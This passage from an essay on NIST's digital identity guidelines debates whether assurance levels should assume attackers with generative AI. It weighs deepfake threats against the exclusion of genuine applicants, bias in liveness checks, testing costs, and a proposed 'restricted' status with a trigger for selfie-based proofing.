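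The best argument against assuming AI at every level is that levels exist so that low-risk services can accept some risk. If every level had to withstand the strongest attacker with the best AI, IAL1 would cost as much as IAL3. But a framework can assume that every attacker has AI and still vary the effort and tools it expects at each level. For example, IAL1 could assume an hour's work with free tools, IAL2 a week with anything on public sale, and IAL3 several months with restricted tools. AI would then count as ordinary equipment, like a printer. Somebody would have to keep a current list of which tools are free or on sale, but that is less work than rewriting the guidelines.

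The assumption of "an attacker with AI" is too vague to be useful by itself because it doesn't specify which model a laboratory should use, for how long or with how many attempts. It may also overemphasize AI. ID.me warned NIST that a criminal could make a high-quality fake licence with generative AI, or pay a few dollars for a physical counterfeit that looks just like the original. If so, a document check that fails against the AI version also fails against the counterfeit, and did so before the AI existed.

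A better assumption would describe what the attacker has. For IAL2, the assumption could be that the attacker holds the victim's personal details, a convincing copy of their licence and a convincing moving image of their face. The wording would stay the same when the tools change. A provider could then go through the woman's enrolment and ask what still protects her. Inspecting the licence's appearance and the selfie would count for little unless the provider had evidence that these checks detect such fakes. The code sent to her own phone, the notice to her validated address and a signed document would count for much more.

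This assumption may be too pessimistic for most fraud. Many impostors will have poor fakes, and the selfie check will stop them. A provider should therefore keep the check, but shouldn't claim that it protects the woman from someone who has put effort into targeting her. IAL2 is meant to limit targeted attacks as well as scaled ones.

An agency can assume that attackers have AI without waiting for NIST. Biometric Update's *ATARC publishes implementation guide for NIST SP 800-63-4* describes a guide that takes agencies through tailoring, including the mandatory assessment of threat resistance. But if each agency defines the attacker differently, providers will face many different demands. ID.me complained that a provider with 50 federal customers might face 50 annual reviews of its fraud controls, and proposed that agencies reuse one independent assessment. A shared definition of the attacker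 would make it easier to reuse an assessment.

### People who would fail a stricter check

Stricter checks also reject more genuine people. EPIC and the ACLU pointed to the pandemic, when state agencies quickly adopted ID.me's service for unemployment claims. Applicants had to upload documents and take selfies, and those the software rejected waited hours in online queues. People without a smartphone camera or reliable internet could be shut out of benefits. Migrants using a US border agency's app, and the people helping them, documented more liveness errors for Black and Indigenous faces, especially in poor light. These accounts don't establish an error rate, but they fit Howard and colleagues' results in near darkness.

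Checks that don't depend on appearance exclude people too. ID.me estimated that the draft's requirement to confirm every core detail, such as an address, against records would cut pass rates in the lowest-income communities by about 50%. It said those affected would include students living away from home, Americans abroad, homeless people and people without a credit history. The company gave no calculation and proposed searching for duplicate faces and checking the phone's location instead, so its estimate needs independent confirmation. Still, it is plausible that such checks exclude more poor applicants, because they rely on things these applicants are less likely to have, such as a record, a phone or a signed document.

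Behavioural checks add a different harm, because a provider that records how applicants move the mouse may collect medical information without meaning to. EPIC and the ACLU cite research that used mouse movements to look for signs of cognitive impairment and Parkinson's disease.

These arguments are a strong case against making every remote check stricter, but a weaker one against assuming that attackers use AI. EPIC and the ACLU themselves expect generative AI to make remote face and voice checks steadily less reliable. They conclude that agencies should collect fewer biometrics remotely, match faces on the user's own device, and offer strong alternatives in person or with live help. Assuming that attackers use AI can therefore be a reason to offer another way to verify identity.

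Such a route needs staff. Suppose 8% of a service's 100,000 applicants a year fail the remote checks and each then needs half an hour with an employee. That is 4,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs. If stricter checks raise the failures to 20%, the service needs 10,000 hours, or about five jobs. Three more salaries may be a reasonable expense for a national benefits agency. If the agency doesn't hire the extra staff, applicants wait longer, as they did in the pandemic. These figures leave out people who can't travel or who give up before asking for help.

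The 2025 edition of NIST's guidelines requires providers to handle exceptions, but it only recommends offering trusted referees, which an earlier draft had required. A provider can therefore tighten its automated checks without having to offer the human help that EPIC and the ACLU wanted alongside them.

Cowie (2024), commenting for iProov, argued that bias in human reviewers is harder to test for than bias in software. But a provider could test its agents too, as White and colleagues tested passport officers.

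### Cost, and a target that moves

BIO-key, which sells biometric login products, objected to NIST's rule that a biometric must be used with a physical authenticator, because of the cost of giving every user extra hardware. The objection is weaker now that a passkey on the user's own phone can serve as the authenticator, but it still applies to people without a suitable phone, who would need a separate key.

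More frequent testing would also cost more. Wood (2023), who chaired the Biometrics Security iTC, told NIST that the group's guidance stops short of full compliance with the international standard for measuring matching errors, to keep tests affordable. Under the ISO/IEC draft, a high-level injection test takes at least 30 person-days. A provider that repeated it every year, instead of once in three years, would pay for at least 60 extra person-days over three years, or $120,000 at an assumed $2,000 a day. ID.me, which told NIST that it had verified more than 60 million Americans, would pay about 0.2 cents for each of them. A provider with 20,000 users would pay $6 each and might leave the market. Testing a vendor's component once a year and letting small providers rely on the result could reduce their costs, provided the laboratory tested it in the configuration they use.

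EPIC and the ACLU raise an objection that is harder to answer. They argue that government shouldn't enter an arms race with generative AI by repeatedly updating its standards, because each new technology puts off users and brings untested errors. They are right about changes that users notice, such as a new gesture or a requirement to own a newer phone. But a vendor can retrain its detector without changing what the applicant does, and a laboratory can replace the old fakes in its tests with new ones without changing the level's name or grade of attacker. Each round of tests would still have to include genuine users, because retraining can also change which of them the detector rejects.

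Much fraud also needs no AI. Criminals use stolen passwords, phone calls to help desks and cheap counterfeit cards, and published fraud figures can't show what share involves AI. Money spent on deepfake detection isn't available for account recovery, which may be the easier way in. An agency should start with the routes where it loses most. AI still matters for this decision, because it can make old methods cheaper to repeat. EPIC and the ACLU want fraud controls to concentrate on large-scale attacks. Scale is also ID.me's main concern, but it would use face searches to stop repeat fraudsters, which privacy groups are likely to oppose. Device and address checks serve the same purpose without a database of faces.

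### A status between accepted and banned

NIST could also treat the selfie much as it treats text-message codes, which it labels "restricted". That label applies only to login methods, but similar conditions could cover remote face comparison at enrolment. Providers could keep using face comparison if they warned applicants about the risks, offered another route at the same assurance level, and planned for the day when NIST stops accepting it. People who depend on the selfie would not suddenly lose access, and agencies would have a reason to build the other route before they needed it.

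The text codes also show the weakness of this approach, since NIST set no end date and the codes are still in use eight years later. A restriction on selfies would need a trigger, such as a date or a measured failure rate. For example, NIST could stop accepting a selfie as sufficient proof that an applicant owns a document if most products accepted more than 7% of current deepfakes in two consecutive public tests. Providers would know the condition in advance, and NIST wouldn't need to publish a new edition of the guidelines. This trigger would depend on regular public tests with fresh fakes, which the US government has only begun to run.
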